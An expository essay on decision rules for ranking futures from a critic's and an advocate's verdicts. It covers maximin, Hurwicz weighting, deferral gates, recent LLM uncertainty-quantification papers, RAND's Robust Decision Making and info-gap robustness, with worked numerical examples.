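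Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, gives the classic example of what is wrong with choosing by the worst outcome alone. You live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. You would have to fly to Chicago to take the better job, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job in New York, so maximin requires you to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

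Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity. Under maximin, a person should take the Chicago job if a crash is impossible, but the New York job if the probability of a crash is even one in a billion, however good the Chicago job is. He thinks maximin is sensible only when it leads to about the same expected utility as maximizing expected utility would.

Maxmin expected utility can handle his example. If New York is worth 40, Chicago 90 and death 0, and you are sure that the chance of a crash is below one in a million, then Chicago's lowest expected value is above 89.9. The rule favors New York only if the credal set includes distributions under which a crash is likely.

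Whether L has the same trouble depends on how the evaluator reads. A critic of the Chicago job would describe the crash, the funeral and the children left behind. If the evaluator weights these harms by their one-in-a-million probability, L will be close to 90. If the evaluator responds to the description and barely considers the probability, L will be close to 0, and the rule becomes the one Harsanyi ridiculed. A critic should therefore have to state how likely each harm is, although this only helps if the evaluator uses the numbers.

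### Rawls's conditions

Harsanyi was attacking John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Rawls thought they should use maximin. He never claimed that maximin is a good rule for everyday choices, and he gave a counterexample. A person using maximin who must choose between a lottery that pays 0 or n and one that pays 1/n or 1 takes the second, however large n is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* replies that even that choice may be right if you need 1/n to save your life.

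According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls held that three conditions together make maximin rational:

- There is no basis for estimating probabilities, or only a very insecure one.
- The option that maximin selects is acceptable even at its worst, so that the person cares relatively little about gaining more.
- Every other option has a possible outcome that the person could not accept.

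Rawls later said that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role in the argument for maximin. The choice also has to be grave and irrevocable. When probabilities are missing, Harsanyi would treat every position in society as equally likely. Rawls thought this reckless for a choice that nobody can revisit. His defenders compare using maximin in such a case to buying insurance, which doesn't require an unusual fear of risk.

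These conditions do not justify choosing A over C. C scores 52 under the damning account, which clears the bar, so even its worst account describes something the evaluator could accept. There is also no reason to think the evaluator cares little about 25 points of approval. The case for A over B is stronger. B scores 40 under the damning account, and if that score reflects something intolerable rather than merely disappointing, its 95 under the favorable account may not be worth the risk. On Rawls's conditions, then, L is a reasonable way to exclude futures but a poor way to choose between two that have passed.

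Part of the dispute concerns distribution, where maximin means favoring the worst-off person. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that this principle and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The distinction matters for the dam because its critic may describe either a drought that might happen or villagers who will certainly lose their homes.

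Ranking by L can differ from favoring the worst-off. In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Favoring the worst-off means treating the second patient. But a critic of that decision would describe an otherwise healthy person dying for lack of a drug that could have cured them. An evaluator who shares Harsanyi's view would probably find this the more damning account and would treat the first patient.

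### When the critic can make anything look bad

A version of Harsanyi's remark about crossing the street applies to descriptions, because every real future contains some suffering and some risk of disaster, and a good enough writer can build a damning account around them. As critics get better, L falls for all futures, so fewer pass a fixed bar. An AI system that searches thousands of accounts for the one that lowers approval most would come much closer to the true minimum than a human critic does. A critic rewarded for low verdicts also has an incentive to exaggerate.

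If better criticism lowered every L by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, though the bar would no longer work. Equal drops are unlikely, because a long and detailed plan gives the critic more to attack than a vague one, and a future that affects a billion people contains more individual tragedies than one that affects a village. If criticism lowered every L to 0, all the futures would tie and the ranking would be lost too.

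One remedy is to calibrate the bar by having the same critics write damning accounts of things the evaluator knows well and already approves of, such as a vaccination program or a public library. If the vaccination program scores only 35 under its damning account, a bar of 50 is too high for these critics. The bar would need recalibrating whenever the critics improve, and the familiar cases would have to give the critics about as much to criticize as the new ones do.

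### The status quo has a damning account too

An evaluator who rejects every proposal keeps the status quo, which scored 35 under the damning account. If they reject B because its score of 40 misses the bar of 50, they therefore keep something worse by their own standard.

The fixed bar in effect treats rejection as a sure 50. The caution condition of Gilboa and colleagues favors a sure option over an uncertain one, but rejection is uncertain too. The outcome of leaving the valley alone depends on the price of coal, the health of the people who breathe the smoke and the same uncertain rainfall. The condition therefore gives no reason to prefer rejection to another uncertain option.

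Alternatively, a critic can write about the status quo as well, and the status quo's L can serve as the bar. The table compares the two bars, first for the original critics and then for critics who lower every verdict by another 10 points.

| Option | L, original critics | L, better critics |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 30 |
| C | 52 | 42 |
| D | 30 | 20 |
| Status quo | 35 | 25 |
| Futures that reach a fixed bar of 50 | A, C | None |
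| Futures that reach the status quo's L | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The moving bar cancels out any change that affects all the accounts equally. It is also maximin applied consistently, with the status quo ranked as a fifth option.

One weakness of this rule is that a future can pass just by beating a terrible status quo. If the status quo has an L of 10, a future with an L of 12 passes, although the evaluator might do better to keep looking. The critics may also differ in effectiveness. The harms of burning coal are well documented, which helps the critic of the status quo, but readers have lived with them for years and may have stopped reacting. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The order of reading could matter too, so different evaluators should probably read the accounts in different orders.

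Some preference for the status quo may be justified, because a dam is hard to undo, whereas a region that waits can still build it next year. Echenique and colleagues allow for this by using one credal set for the new option and another for the status quo. In their example, a conservative decision-maker may want to hold a new medical treatment to a more demanding standard than the existing one. Enlarging the set for the new option raises the standard it must meet. If the range for the chance of rain widens from 0.3–0.7 to 0.2–0.8, the dam's lowest expected value drops from 41 to 34, just below a status quo with a worst case of 35. This makes the status quo's advantage explicit, so people can argue about its size. A fixed bar also gives the status quo an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on how bad the status quo is and how good the critics are.

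### Strong arguments in favor, or none against

Amgoud and Prade avoid the exemption because they treat doing nothing as a decision and score it the same way as any other. Their cautious criterion, the pessimistic score based on arguments in favor, also differs from L.

Under this rule, an argument for a decision has two ratings, certainty and satisfaction. Its certainty is that of its least certain premise. Its satisfaction is high if the decision achieves all the important goals. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction can be taken as 1 minus the priority of the most important goal that the argument leaves unmet. The argument's strength is the lower of the two ratings, and a decision's pessimistic score is the strength of the strongest argument for it.

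For the dam, suppose supplying the city with power has priority 1 and keeping the villages dry has priority 0.4. The argument for building is that the rain will hold up, so the dam will produce power. If the certainty about the rain is 0.7, the argument has certainty 0.7 and satisfaction 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the pessimistic score is 0.6. Leaving the valley alone keeps the villages dry but provides no power, so its satisfaction is 1 − 1 = 0 and its score is 0.

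An argument against a decision is weak if it has doubtful premises or concerns only a minor goal. Its weakness is the higher of 1 minus its certainty and 1 minus the priority of the goal that the decision defeats. The argument about the villages is certain but concerns a goal of priority 0.4, so its weakness is 0.6. There is no other argument against the dam, so the optimistic score is also 0.6.

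The two scores diverge as the evidence about rain gets weaker. At a certainty of 0.3, the pessimistic score drops to 0.3. If nothing is known about the rain, it drops to 0, because nobody can prove that the dam will produce any power. The optimistic score stays at 0.6 throughout, because only evidence that the rain will fail can lower it.

Going by the damning account is therefore ambiguous. An evaluator who approves a future because the critic found no strong argument against it is using the *optimistic* criterion. The critic may have little to cite against a new technology that nobody has studied, so the future passes because of ignorance. For L to be cautious in Amgoud and Prade's sense, the ground rules must let the critic point out what nobody has shown, and the evaluator must lower their approval in response.

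The cautious criterion is also less extreme than plain maximin. In Harsanyi's example, if survival has priority 1, a good job has priority 0.5 and a safe landing has certainty 0.9, then the argument for Chicago has a strength of 0.9. The argument for New York has a strength of only 0.5, because it leaves the goal of a good job unmet, so even a pessimist would fly to Chicago. This comparison relies on Amgoud and Prade's assumption that certainty and priority share a common scale. The assumption is strong, since it isn't obvious what it means for a premise to be as certain as a goal is important.

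In *A unified setting for inference and decision*, Amgoud (2012) points out that arguments for and against the same decision need not conflict, since the dam can both power the city and flood the villages. She gives arguments about facts, which can conflict, precedence over arguments about what to do, because a decision has no good support if the beliefs behind it are unjustified. This suggests settling the two describers' disputes about rainfall before the evaluator reads either account.

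Amgoud also compares two arguments rated on a scale from 0 to 5, one with certainty 3 and importance 2, the other with certainty 1 and importance 5. If an argument is only as strong as its lower rating, the first is stronger. She calls this way of combining the ratings open to discussion, and it is hard to accept when the second argument is a critic's warning that the dam could burst and drown a town.

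## Treating the gap between verdicts as uncertainty

Ranking futures by L ignores the favorable verdict. A milder form of caution keeps both verdicts and treats the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. The evaluator can apply a *penalty*, which subtracts some multiple of the gap from a future's score, or a *gate*, which leaves the score unchanged but defers the decision if the gap exceeds a limit. During deferral, the evaluator keeps the status quo and finds out more before approving or rejecting the future.

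### The penalty is a weighted average

Start from the midpoint of the two verdicts and subtract λ times the gap:

S = (L + U)/2 − λ(U − L).

Collecting the terms in L and U gives

S = (1/2 + λ)L + (1/2 − λ)U.

This is the *Hurwicz rule*, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. It scores an option by α times its worst evaluation plus (1 − α) times its best, and here α = 1/2 + λ. So subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is the same as giving the critic's verdict more weight than the advocate's.

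| Future | λ = 0 (midpoint) | λ = 1/4 | λ = 1/2 (L alone) | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 57.5 | 55 | 50 |
| B | 67.5 | 53.75 | 40 | 12.5 |
| C | 71 | 61.5 | 52 | 33 |
| D | 37.5 | 33.75 | 30 | 22.5 |

B is ahead of A at the midpoint but falls behind once λ exceeds 1/6, and it drops below the bar of 50 when λ reaches about 0.32. C stays ahead of A until λ is about 0.39.

When λ is above 1/2, the weight on U is negative, so raising the favorable verdict lowers the score. Suppose λ = 1 and C's advocate finds a better account that raises U from 90 to 100. The midpoint rises by 5, but the gap rises by 10, so C's score falls from 33 to 28. The last column also puts D above B, although B has the higher verdict under both accounts. The problem is easy to miss until one writes out the weights, because "the midpoint minus the gap" sounds like a natural rule.

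Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes the Hurwicz rule as a game between two selves. A pessimistic self and an optimistic self each pick a distribution from the credal set. The option's score is its expected value under a blend of the two distributions, with weight α on the pessimist's. For the dam, the pessimist picks a 0.3 chance of adequate rain and the optimist picks 0.7. If α is 3/4, the blended chance is 0.4 and the dam is worth 20 + 70 × 0.4 = 48. Neither self gains from knowing what the other picked, so it doesn't matter who moves first. The same is true of an advocate and a critic if separate people read their accounts, but if one person reads both, the second writer can respond to the first.

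An evaluator who considers only chances of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, and judges by the worst case alone, also values the dam at 48. As Bardier and colleagues note, different combinations of a credal set and a weight can produce the same ranking. A λ that suits one pair of describers may therefore be too large for a more skilled pair. If the more skilled pair lowers L by 10 and raises U by 10, a future's midpoint stays the same, but with λ = 1/4 its score drops by 5.

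### Completing the hope-and-prepare order

The Hurwicz rule also has a more principled justification. The hope-and-prepare order ranks one option above another only when the comparisons of worst and best cases agree, so it leaves A, B and C unranked. Somebody who has to choose among them needs a complete ranking. Bardier and colleagues prove that if this ranking preserves the original order and satisfies continuity, monotonicity and certainty independence, it must score every option by

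α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case,

with the same α between 0 and 1 for all options. This excludes any λ above 1/2.

One can see why without the full proof. Let V(L, U) be the score of an option with those two bounds, on a scale where a sure amount b scores b. Certainty independence implies that stretching both bounds by the same factor, or adding the same sure amount to both, does the same to the score. An option with bounds 0 and 1 becomes an option with bounds L and U if we stretch it by U − L and add L, so

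V(L, U) = L + (U − L) × V(0, 1).

Writing V(0, 1) as 1 − α turns this into αL + (1 − α)U. In the hope-and-prepare order, the option with bounds 0 and 1 ranks between a sure 0 and a sure 1, so α lies between 0 and 1.

The theorem leaves the choice of α open. It also lets the worst and best cases come from different credal sets, as long as the sets overlap.

Certainty independence is the condition most open to question. Consider an evaluator who treats any future with L below 20 as intolerable and ranks the rest by their midpoints. They prefer a future with verdicts of 25 and 35 to one with verdicts of 15 and 85. If all four verdicts rise by 10, the second future becomes tolerable and ranks higher, with a midpoint of 60 against 40. The evaluator's rule therefore violates certainty independence, but it is close to the use of maximin that Rawls's conditions support. The theorem gives the right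 formula for an evaluator who wants to be equally cautious at every level of approval, but it doesn't show that an evaluator should want this.

### A planner who marks down disagreement

Naik and Reck reach a different kind of penalty by starting from a planner's uncertainty about which frame reveals what a person truly wants.

Suppose first that the planner can give each frame a definite probability of being the right one, accepts the independence axiom of expected utility, and can compare levels of welfare across frames. The planner then maximizes

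Σ ψ(θ) ω(v(x, θ)),

where ψ(θ) is the probability of frame θ, v(x, θ) is the welfare from policy x according to that frame, and ω is an increasing function. If ω flattens out as welfare rises, Naik and Reck call the planner *paternalistically risk averse*. Such a planner's objective is approximately ω of the average welfare minus a term proportional to the variance across frames. Of two policies with the same average, the planner prefers the one on which the frames disagree less.

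For instance, let the critic's and advocate's frames be equally likely, and let ω be the logarithm. The exact objective then ranks futures by √(L × U), which gives 59.8 for A, 61.6 for B, 68.4 for C and 36.7 for D. B scores 5.9 points below its midpoint, and A only 0.2 below. Raising C's favorable verdict to 100 increases its score to 72.1. Although this rule marks down disagreement, a higher favorable verdict never lowers a future's score.

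The defect can return if someone replaces the exact objective with a shortcut, such as the average minus a fixed multiple of the variance. Some researchers use variance penalties with groups of reward models in AI training. With two equally weighted verdicts, the variance is the square of half the gap. If the multiple is 0.04, C scores 71 − 0.04 × 19² = 56.6. Raising its favorable verdict to 100 lowers its score to 76 − 0.04 × 24² = 53.0.

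A planner who can't justify a single set of probabilities may use a range of them. Under the axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which include a preference for hedging, the planner judges each future by the lowest weighted average in that range. Suppose the best guess is that the two frames deserve equal weight, but any weight from 1/4 to 3/4 on the critic's frame is plausible. The lowest average puts 3/4 on the lower verdict, L, which is the Hurwicz rule with λ = 1/4. Here a smaller λ means the planner is less sure of the weights, and λ can't exceed 1/2 because a range centered on equal weights always puts at least half the weight on L in the lowest average.

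Naik and Reck apply their approach to default options, among other policies. An extreme default can look attractive if people's reluctance to opt out is merely a bias, but bad if opting out is a real burden. A planner who is unsure which view is right has reason to avoid extreme defaults.

Applying this to an advocate and a critic requires a 60 after a frightening account to mean the same as a 60 after a pleasant one. Naik and Reck suggest measuring welfare from a baseline situation on which the frames agree, though they don't claim to have solved the problem. An evaluator could rate a familiar project, such as an existing bridge, after reading each account of the dam. If the bridge scores 70 after one account and 55 after the other, part of the gap between the dam's scores probably comes from the evaluator using the scale differently.

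### Deferring when the gap is wide

With a gate limit of 30, the evaluator compares the midpoint with the bar of 50 only when the gap is within the limit. A has a gap of 10 and a midpoint of 60, so the evaluator approves it. D has a gap of 15 and a midpoint of 37.5, so the evaluator rejects it. B and C have gaps of 55 and 38, so the evaluator defers both decisions.

The gate has the same defect as a large penalty. If C's favorable verdict were 80, its gap would be 28 and the evaluator would approve it at a midpoint of 66. Raising that verdict to 90 turns the approval into a deferral. A worse damning verdict can also help a future. If D's fell from 30 to 10, its gap would be 35 and the evaluator would defer D instead of rejecting it. (A critic who can't get a future rejected might therefore try to force a deferral.)

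Deferring C is odd, since both of its verdicts clear the bar. A better rule is to approve if L reaches the bar, reject if U falls short of it, and defer otherwise. This rule approves A and C, rejects D and defers B. Raising either verdict can move a future from rejection to deferral, or from deferral to approval, but never the other way.

This rule also defers a future with verdicts of 49 and 51. That may seem excessive, but an exception for small gaps would bring the defect back. If the evaluator decided that future by its midpoint, the future would pass, but raising its favorable verdict to 85 would make the evaluator defer it again.

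### A wide gap without ignorance

The case for a penalty or a gate is weaker if the gap doesn't measure uncertainty. A known trade-off, like the one between the city and the villages, can create a wide gap without any uncertainty.

Automated systems make the same mistake. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) treats disagreement between prediction heads, parts of a network that each make their own prediction, as a sign of missing knowledge. The heads' predictions differed on reviews such as "great food, terrible service", although the sentiment about each was clear. Reviews like this dominated a category labeled "DATA", but more data would not settle how much good service should count.

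Strong evidence on both sides also differs from no evidence. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a method for automated scientific discovery, represents a language model's belief in a hypothesis as a distribution of probabilities. The distribution should be narrow and centered on 0.5 when the evidence is strong and evenly balanced, and spread out when there is no relevant evidence. To capture the second case, the method lets the model answer "cannot comment". An advocate and a critic might get verdicts of 80 and 20 in either case, so the evaluator should probably be able to answer "cannot comment" too.

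Researchers also disagree about how to define uncertainty. Suppose hydrologists have narrowed their models of the river down to two, one in which the rain is certain to hold up and one in which it is certain to fail. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) points out that uncertainty is then very high if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means the number of models left. The gap between verdicts resembles uncertainty in the first sense, which seems more useful for deciding about the dam because the two models lead to opposite decisions.

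A gap may reflect the evaluator more than the future. According to *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument* (2025), bad arguments can easily mislead language models that started with the right answer. If such a model replaces the human evaluator, it could produce a wide gap on a question it had already answered correctly.

### A narrow gap without knowledge

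If neither describer knows that the dam sits on a geological fault, the verdicts might be 60 and 65. The small gap would suggest near-certainty, and no penalty or gate would catch the problem.

Language models show a similar pattern. *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* finds that a model may answer a question confidently and wrongly, yet answer it correctly when asked in a different form. Repeating the original question and checking whether the answers agree would miss the error. The paper's remedy is to vary the question and have several agents discuss the answers.

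Using different models also helps. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested models that could decline the questions they were most uncertain about. Measuring uncertainty by disagreement between models, as well as by each model's disagreement with itself, lowered the error rate at nearly every share of questions answered. This is a reason to recruit describers with different backgrounds, though doing so won't help with the fault unless at least one of them knows about it.

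### Estimating uncertainty by arguing both sides

Several recent methods have language models argue for and against a claim to judge how likely it is to be true. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) describes *argumentative language models*, in which the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then an argument for and an argument against each of those. The claim and all six arguments each receive a strength, and a calculation combines the seven strengths into one final score. That score doesn't show whether the two sides were both strong or both weak.

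A small mistake in the instructions can distort the result. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, found one in an earlier prompt, which told the model to write an argument for or against a claim only if there was some chance that the claim was true. The model could therefore fail to argue against a claim it rated as false, when that argument should have been strongest. With an advocate and a critic, a mistake like this would leave L too high for the worst futures.

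The advocates' own confidence is a poor substitute for the evaluator's verdicts. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters initially put their chance of winning at 72.9 percent on average, although two opponents' chances must average 50 percent. By the closing round, the average had risen to 83.3 percent. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides claimed at least a 75 percent chance of winning.

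One can also skip the opposing accounts and ask for a range directly. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, which lists the co-hosts, England and Wales, as separate options. A probability of 0.5 for each could reflect evidence that both are right or a lack of evidence for preferring either, and a range can distinguish these cases.

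When a question has several possible answers, they approximate ignorance as 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. A model with lower probabilities of 0.45 for England, 0.45 for Wales and 0 for two other options would score 0.1, while one with 0.1 for each of the four options would score 0.6.

To test whether ranges separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Yang and colleagues gave a model examples of words transformed by a hidden rule, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. They also put some letters into lower case at random, which no number of examples could help predict. As this noise increased, the model's single probabilities became more uncertain, while the width of the ranges barely changed. That is the desired result, because the noise made the answers more varied without making the rule less clear.

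An evaluator who has read both accounts of the dam could give a range in the same way. But judging a dam is very different from solving word puzzles, and in the loaded-dice test from the first section, a judge's stated confidence did not predict its error. *Refine and Align* (2025), which uses debate to improve confidence estimates for questions about images, suggests a more detailed questionnaire. Each agent gives separate ratings for the question's ambiguity, the question's complexity and the agent's ability to answer it, then gives its overall confidence. Separate ratings would at least let the evaluator say why the verdicts differ.

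### When waiting is worth its cost

Deferral is closely related to the *reject option* in machine learning, which lets a classifier decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the classifier should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c. With c = 0.2, it should answer only if it is at least 80 percent sure. A gap of 30 points isn't a probability of error, so an evaluator can't use this rule to decide where to set the limit.

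Researchers often tune the limit on questions with known answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) tries a range of confidence thresholds, and its accuracy measure credits both correct answers and abstentions where the answer would have been wrong. *Second Guess* (2026) needs no threshold. It asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" to the options the second time, and counts any change of answer as an abstention. For futures, the closest equivalent to questions with known answers would be past projects, such as dams that have stood for thirty years, with accounts written using only what people knew beforehand.

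The *value of information* gives a more direct test of whether to wait. Suppose the dam is worth 90 with adequate rain and 20 without it, and the alternative is worth a sure 50. If the chance of adequate rain is 0.5, building now is worth 55. If a study first revealed whether the rain will be adequate, the region could build if so and choose the alternative if not, which is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70. The region should therefore wait for the study if the study and the delay would together reduce that value by less than 15.

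The same calculation works with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7, the study is worth between 9 and about 17. If waiting costs less than 9, it is worthwhile under every distribution in the credal set. A real study would leave some uncertainty, so these figures are upper limits on what the region should pay.

Information is only valuable if it could change the decision. If C's two verdicts are the limits of what further study could show, no study would take C below 50, so waiting would gain nothing despite the gap of 38. B could end up on either side of the bar, so more information might help, but only if the gap between its verdicts comes from something a study could resolve.

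*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that existing methods for abstaining don't distinguish an ambiguous question from a model's own lack of knowledge. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) instead has the model write a follow-up question and decide who could answer it. If the follow-up has a definite, objective answer, the model searches for documents. If the answer depends on what the user wants, it asks the user. For the dam, a question about rainfall would go to a hydrologist. A question about how much the six villages should count would go to the people with the authority to decide, and probably to the villagers too.

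## Robust decision-making: how far an account can be wrong

The rules so far make no allowance for error in either verdict. But a critic can miss a future's worst flaw and an advocate can miss its greatest benefit, so a fully informed evaluator's approval may lie outside the range from L to U. In robust decision-making, planners start with a proposed decision and work out how wrong the information behind it could be before the decision would turn out badly.

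### Testing a plan against many scenarios

*Robust Decision Making*, or RDM, is a method from the American research organization RAND. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts normally predict the future and then recommend the best plan for that prediction. In RDM they start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. There are four steps:

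1. The people involved agree on their goals, the actions open to them and the uncertainties that matter.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how the plan performs in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. Planners look for changes that would cope with those conditions and decide whether the changes are worth the trouble. A revised plan goes through the same steps again.

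In one application, RAND tested the 2005 plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The plan was to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and it did not account for climate change. RAND simulated the plan up to 2030 in 200 cases, which differed in climate, in how well the agency met its targets and in social and economic conditions. The agency counted a case as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

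The analysts had varied six uncertain factors, and costs were high when three changes occurred together: precipitation fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of it that seeped into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

RAND then tested a version that kept the same near-term actions but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the shortfall passed a set threshold. This cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with extra recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, and this plan failed in 25 cases. A longer list of improvements would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out.

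Most of the improvement came from a commitment to keep checking, which an evaluator who could only approve or reject the 2005 plan could not have asked for. The plan failed in 120 of 200 cases, but this doesn't mean it had a 60 percent chance of failure, because the count depends on which cases the analysts included. The plan would have failed more often if they had included more dry climates.

### What a critic and an advocate could add

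At the first step, the two describers can point out assumptions that everyone else has overlooked. Lempert and colleagues give an example from 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied this compensation from 0 to 100 percent, along with 16 other factors, and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any level of compensation above zero. An advocate for the guarantee would have had a strong reason to point out that assumption.

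The describers should stay out of the second step, because a critic of the dam would choose dry scenarios and an advocate wet ones. It would be better for hydrologists to set the range of rainfall and for a computer program to spread the scenarios evenly across it.

At the third step, analysts can check a damning account. Suppose a critic had warned that the Inland Empire plan would fail if the region got drier. The simulations would have shown that the warning was incomplete, because less precipitation caused high costs only when combined with the other two conditions. The advocate could then argue that this combination is unlikely, which would be a narrower and more useful dispute than one over whether the plan is good.

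At the fourth step, the advocate's main job is to propose repairs, and the critic's is to find problems the repairs would cause. If the advocate suggests a smaller reservoir backed up by a gas plant, the critic can ask who would pay for a plant that stands idle in wet years. The evaluator then reads new accounts of the revised project.

Robust decision-making depends on a model that links assumptions to consequences. RAND had a detailed model of the water supply, but no such model exists for most futures described in a few pages. An evaluator could perhaps read a dozen descriptions of the dam under different conditions. A language model used in place of the evaluator could read thousands, but the results would only be as good as its predictions of what the evaluator would approve.

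### Robustness and opportuneness

An evaluator who has only two verdicts can still do a simpler calculation of the same kind. It comes from *info-gap theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for cases where nobody knows how large the errors in an estimate might be. His lecture notes, *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2018), apply it to a beam that breaks if the bending force on it exceeds a critical value. The beam's robustness is the largest error in the estimated load at which the beam still can't fail.

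For a future, let m be the midpoint of the two verdicts and w half the gap. Suppose the approval of a fully informed evaluator lies within h half-gaps of the midpoint, between m − hw and m + hw. When h is 1, this range runs from L to U, and a larger h allows for describers who missed the extremes. *Robustness* is the largest h at which the whole range still reaches the bar b:

ĥ = max {h ≥ 0 : m − hw ≥ b} = (m − b)/w, if m ≥ b.

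*Opportuneness* concerns the chance of a windfall. It is the smallest h at which the range includes some ambitious level a:

β̂ = min {h ≥ 0 : m + hw ≥ a} = (a − m)/w, if m ≤ a.

A low value is good here, because it means that a small error in the right direction would be enough.

| Future | Midpoint | Half-gap | Robustness (bar of 50) | Opportuneness (level of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
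| B | 67.5 | 27.5 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| C | 71 | 19 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| D | 37.5 | 7.5 | Fails at once | 7.0 |

A is the most robust and B is the closest to a windfall. Robustness is at least 1 exactly when L reaches the bar, so an evaluator who accepts every future with a robustness of 1 or more is using the damning account alone. The calculation adds a measure of how comfortably each future passes. Robustness is also closely related to the penalty for uncertainty, since subtracting h half-gaps from the midpoint means subtracting h/2 times the gap. B's robustness of 0.64 is therefore twice the penalty of about 0.32 at which B dropped below the bar.

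A better favorable verdict can lower robustness, just as it can lower the result when the penalty is large. If A's favorable verdict rose from 65 to 95 and its damning verdict stayed at 55, its robustness would fall from 2.0 to 1.25.

The ranking also depends heavily on measuring errors in half-gaps. If errors are equally large for every future, it makes more sense to compare how many points each midpoint can lose before it misses the bar. C can lose 21, B 17.5 and A 10, which puts A last. Ben-Haim (2010) cites "proxy theorems" that give conditions under which a more robust choice is also more likely to succeed. For verdicts, this would be true if errors measured in half-gaps followed the same probability distribution for every future. That is plausible if A's gap is narrow because there is little to discover about A, but not if both of its describers were careless.

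How robust a decision can be depends on the expected cost the decision-maker will accept. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, consider how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250 when nobody knows the probability that an animal is infected. Letting an infection through costs 10 million units. If officials set a limit of 500,000 on the expected cost, the most robust choice is to test 2 animals, which stays within the limit for any infection probability up to about 0.02 percent. If they raise the limit to 3 million, the most robust choice is to test 10 animals, which stays within it for any probability up to about 0.15 percent.

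Troffaes and Gosling also prove that, under fairly general conditions, every info-gap solution is maximal for a suitably chosen credal set, so no other option beats it under every distribution in that set.

### Is this just maximin around a guess?

*A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, by the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, argues that info-gap robustness is a simple instance of Wald's maximin. We can see this by having the evaluator choose a future and claim a value of h for it. The claim scores h if every approval within h half-gaps of the midpoint reaches the bar, and 0 otherwise. The best worst-case score is 2.0 for A and 1.1 for C, because any larger claim would score 0 in its worst case. Maximin therefore gives the same ranking as robustness.

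Sniedovich's more damaging criticism is that the analysis is local. It starts from a single estimate that is, by info-gap theory's own assumptions, little better than a guess, and it examines only values near that estimate. He therefore considers it thoroughly unsuitable for severe uncertainty. For instance, A's robustness of 2.0 covers approvals from 50 to 70, but the calculation can't show whether a fully informed evaluator would give A only 10.

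Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, because h has no fixed value and the range around the estimate can usually grow without limit. He accepts that the starting estimate influences the decision, but says that using it doesn't mean assuming it is correct.

He also denies that his rule is the same as maximin. To apply maximin, a decision-maker must know how large the errors can be, but robustness requires only the lowest acceptable result. The two rules can disagree even when the decision-maker knows both. Suppose errors can be as large as one half-gap and the evaluator raises the bar to 57. Maximin selects A, whose worst approval is 55 compared with 52 for C, although neither reaches the bar. A's robustness is now (60 − 57)/5 = 0.6 and C's is (71 − 57)/19 = 0.74, so info-gap theory selects C, which can tolerate larger errors than A and still reach 57.

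Ben-Haim concedes that an observer can always describe one kind of choice as the other by supposing that the decision-maker believes the error has a suitable size. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), on Sniedovich's website, replies that the properly formulated version of maximin gives exactly the same results as info-gap robustness. The two seem to have different uses of maximin in mind. Sniedovich applies it to the size of the error that a choice tolerates, while Ben-Haim compares his rule with maximin applied to the reward.

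The charge about locality is harder to answer. Robustness depends only on how far the range can grow before the first failure, even though a growing range eventually includes every possible approval. That distance depends on where the range starts. The midpoint between approval under the advocate's account and approval under the critic's is a particularly weak starting point because nobody has recorded that level of approval.

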